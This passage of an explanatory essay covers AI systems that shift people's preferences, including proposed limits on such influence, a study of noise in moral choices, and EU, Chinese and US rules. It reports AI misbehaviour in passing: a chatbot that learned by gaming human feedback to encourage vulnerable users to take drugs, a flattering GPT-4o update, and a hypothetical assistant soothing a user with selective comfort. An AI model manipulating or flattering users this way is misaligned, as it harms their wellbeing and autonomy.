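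Removing the reward is therefore enough only if side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if somebody presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also point out that the articles a man finds most interesting might be the ones that radicalise him, and a recommender with nothing to gain from his becoming an extremist would still show them to him. Derek's tastes could change in a similar way, because an assistant that gets no credit for changing them can still get credit for his poems.

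The method also needs an estimate of how someone's preferences would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide this for effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. It is much harder to check a simulation of a person than one of a footpath.

### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran treat influence as normal and unavoidable. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, would let a system try to improve a person's life as a whole, but only within five limits on how it changes that person.

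| Limit | What it asks of the system | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values too much at odds | How to separate these layers and measure conflict between them |
| Reflective endorsement | Don't leave people wishing things had gone differently | How to ask, and which past choices to ask about |
| Bounded influence | Don't move preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone otherwise | The measure of distance, the size of the limits, and the baseline |
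| Epistemic integrity | Don't add to the factual errors behind people's preferences | How to measure error when the evidence is poor |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want | How to count options when the system also affects what people want |

The limits partly make up for each other's faults. After a year of soothing, Alice would pass the test of reflective endorsement because it uses her final preferences. Bounded influence might still rule out the assistant's behavior, since she would have moved far from where she was heading.

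Kanwal and Tran write four of the limits as inequalities, and bounded influence has odd results if taken literally. It adds up the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at every step. If a chatbot cured a man's fear of flying, the difference would count again every day, so over a long enough period any fixed limit would forbid the cure. A manipulation that wore off within a week would add much less to the total. The distance is also measured between averages, so a feed that was equally likely to push a centrist to the far left or the far right could stay within the limit, because her average position wouldn't change.

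These are problems with a proposal that Kanwal and Tran present as a first sketch. They say that their five limits are not the only defensible ones, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose life is already heading towards addiction or violence. The proposal is most useful as a list of what somebody would have to measure before claiming that a system influences people acceptably. Nobody has measured these things yet, and one of the most basic difficulties is recognising that a person's values have changed at all.

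### Telling a change from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six dilemmas came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

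When people faced the same dilemma repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the dilemma, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. No system was trying to influence them, so moral answers can vary by roughly this much without any influence from AI.

That much variation would make a simple check on AI influence misleading. Suppose a woman randomly gives her less usual answer to a question 10% of the time. If a company asks her in January and again in June, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ even though her values haven't changed. Repeated questions and a comparison group would help distinguish random variation from real change. But Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences also helps to form them, so very frequent checks could themselves influence people.

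Some of the variation may have been real change. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, in which case an AI should ignore their later answers, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow those answers. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well. Their participants answered hypothetical questions over a few days, so the study can't show how often people's morals change over years.

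### Laws and company rules

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question of whose values should count, and have regulated particular techniques, harms and products. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

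A company can break the ban without meaning to, because a distorting effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to manipulation that a system learns by gaming human feedback. The Act therefore fits cases like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs. Alice's case would be harder, because a regulator would have to show that choosing comforting truths was a manipulative technique. Damage to her health could count, since the Act recognises harm that builds up over time. The ban would not cover a feed that narrowed millions of people's interests without seriously harming any of them.

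China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, are aimed more directly at dependence. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required companies to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations, which would make it harder for them to keep people talking in order to collect data. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were set to disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached. A ban on design goals does less to prevent dependence that nobody intended, such as dependence caused by flattery that a chatbot learned in training. The reminder is also tied to continuous use, so someone who consults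 a companion for ten minutes, twenty times a day, might never see it.

In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California requires a notice where users might otherwise think they're talking to a person, and break reminders for users the company knows are minors. These laws could catch a company that ignores a suicidal user or passes off a chatbot as a person. They do much less about flattery, which in experiments by Cheng and colleagues worked about as well when people thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators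 removed that before passing it.

AI companies' own rules go further on paper. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda, including by selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude shouldn't optimise for engagement or reliance, and should accept only the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats a model's ability to manipulate people as a danger to test for, but it covers large changes of belief in high-stakes settings, not everyday flattery.

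The selective comfort Alice received would break OpenAI's rule if the assistant was pursuing an agenda, and Anthropic's if, on reflection, she wouldn't endorse her reliance on it. But after a year of being soothed, she might endorse it. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will follow it. The *Model Spec* already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

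Outsiders can test a chatbot for flattery, but they can't find out whether its training rewards flattery unless they know what the company rewards. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document what they designed a model to optimise for and to give regulators that documentation on request, though it doesn't require them to tell users.
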